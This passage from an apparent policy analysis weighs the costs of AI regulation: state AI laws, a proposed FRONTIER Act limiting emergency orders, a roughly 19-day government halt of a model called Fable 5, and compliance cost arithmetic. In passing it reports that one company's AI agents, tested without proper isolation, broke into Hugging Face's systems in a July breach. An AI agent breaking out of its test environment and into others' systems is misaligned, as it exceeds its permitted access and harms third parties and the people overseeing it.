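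Schruers warns of real conflicts, but the example he gave the panel came from online safety, where some laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and most of them do not concern frontier models. Congress could remove much of the duplication by creating one report and one audit that every state had to accept for the duties they covered. Stricter state laws would remain in force.

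### What it costs to have no rules

Having no rules also costs money, mostly for people whose losses are not counted in compliance budgets. Hugging Face had to repair its systems after the July breach, and OpenAI paused training and now faces lawsuits. Neither company appears to have published what the breach cost it.

The damage from lost trust is even harder to estimate, and it can spread to companies that did nothing wrong. Few customers can tell which developers isolate their tests properly, so a break-in by one company's agents makes all agents look riskier. A careful developer might welcome published audits, partly because they would help it stand out.

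Without settled rules, companies also risk sudden orders such as the one that took Fable 5 offline for about 19 days. At $15 million a day, the figure used in the first example of delay, that halt would cost $285 million. The daily cost could be higher for a halt than for a delay, because some users have already built the model into their work. A $25 million compliance programme would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a halt by nine percentage points. A 30-day review would cost $450 million for each model, more than the halt, so it would need other benefits to justify it. Testing doesn't reliably prevent halts, since the government had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before it launched.

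A statute could make emergency orders less damaging by limiting them. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Under the Act, officials could not use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the order against Fable 5 cited the danger of foreign military use, so officials might still have argued that export law applied.

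The largest potential harm from having no rules is a major attack that rules would have prevented. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment. If frontier developers spent a combined $100 million a year on compliance, the rules would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of an attack on that scale by one percentage point. Nobody has shown that any existing frontier law reduces the risk by that much.
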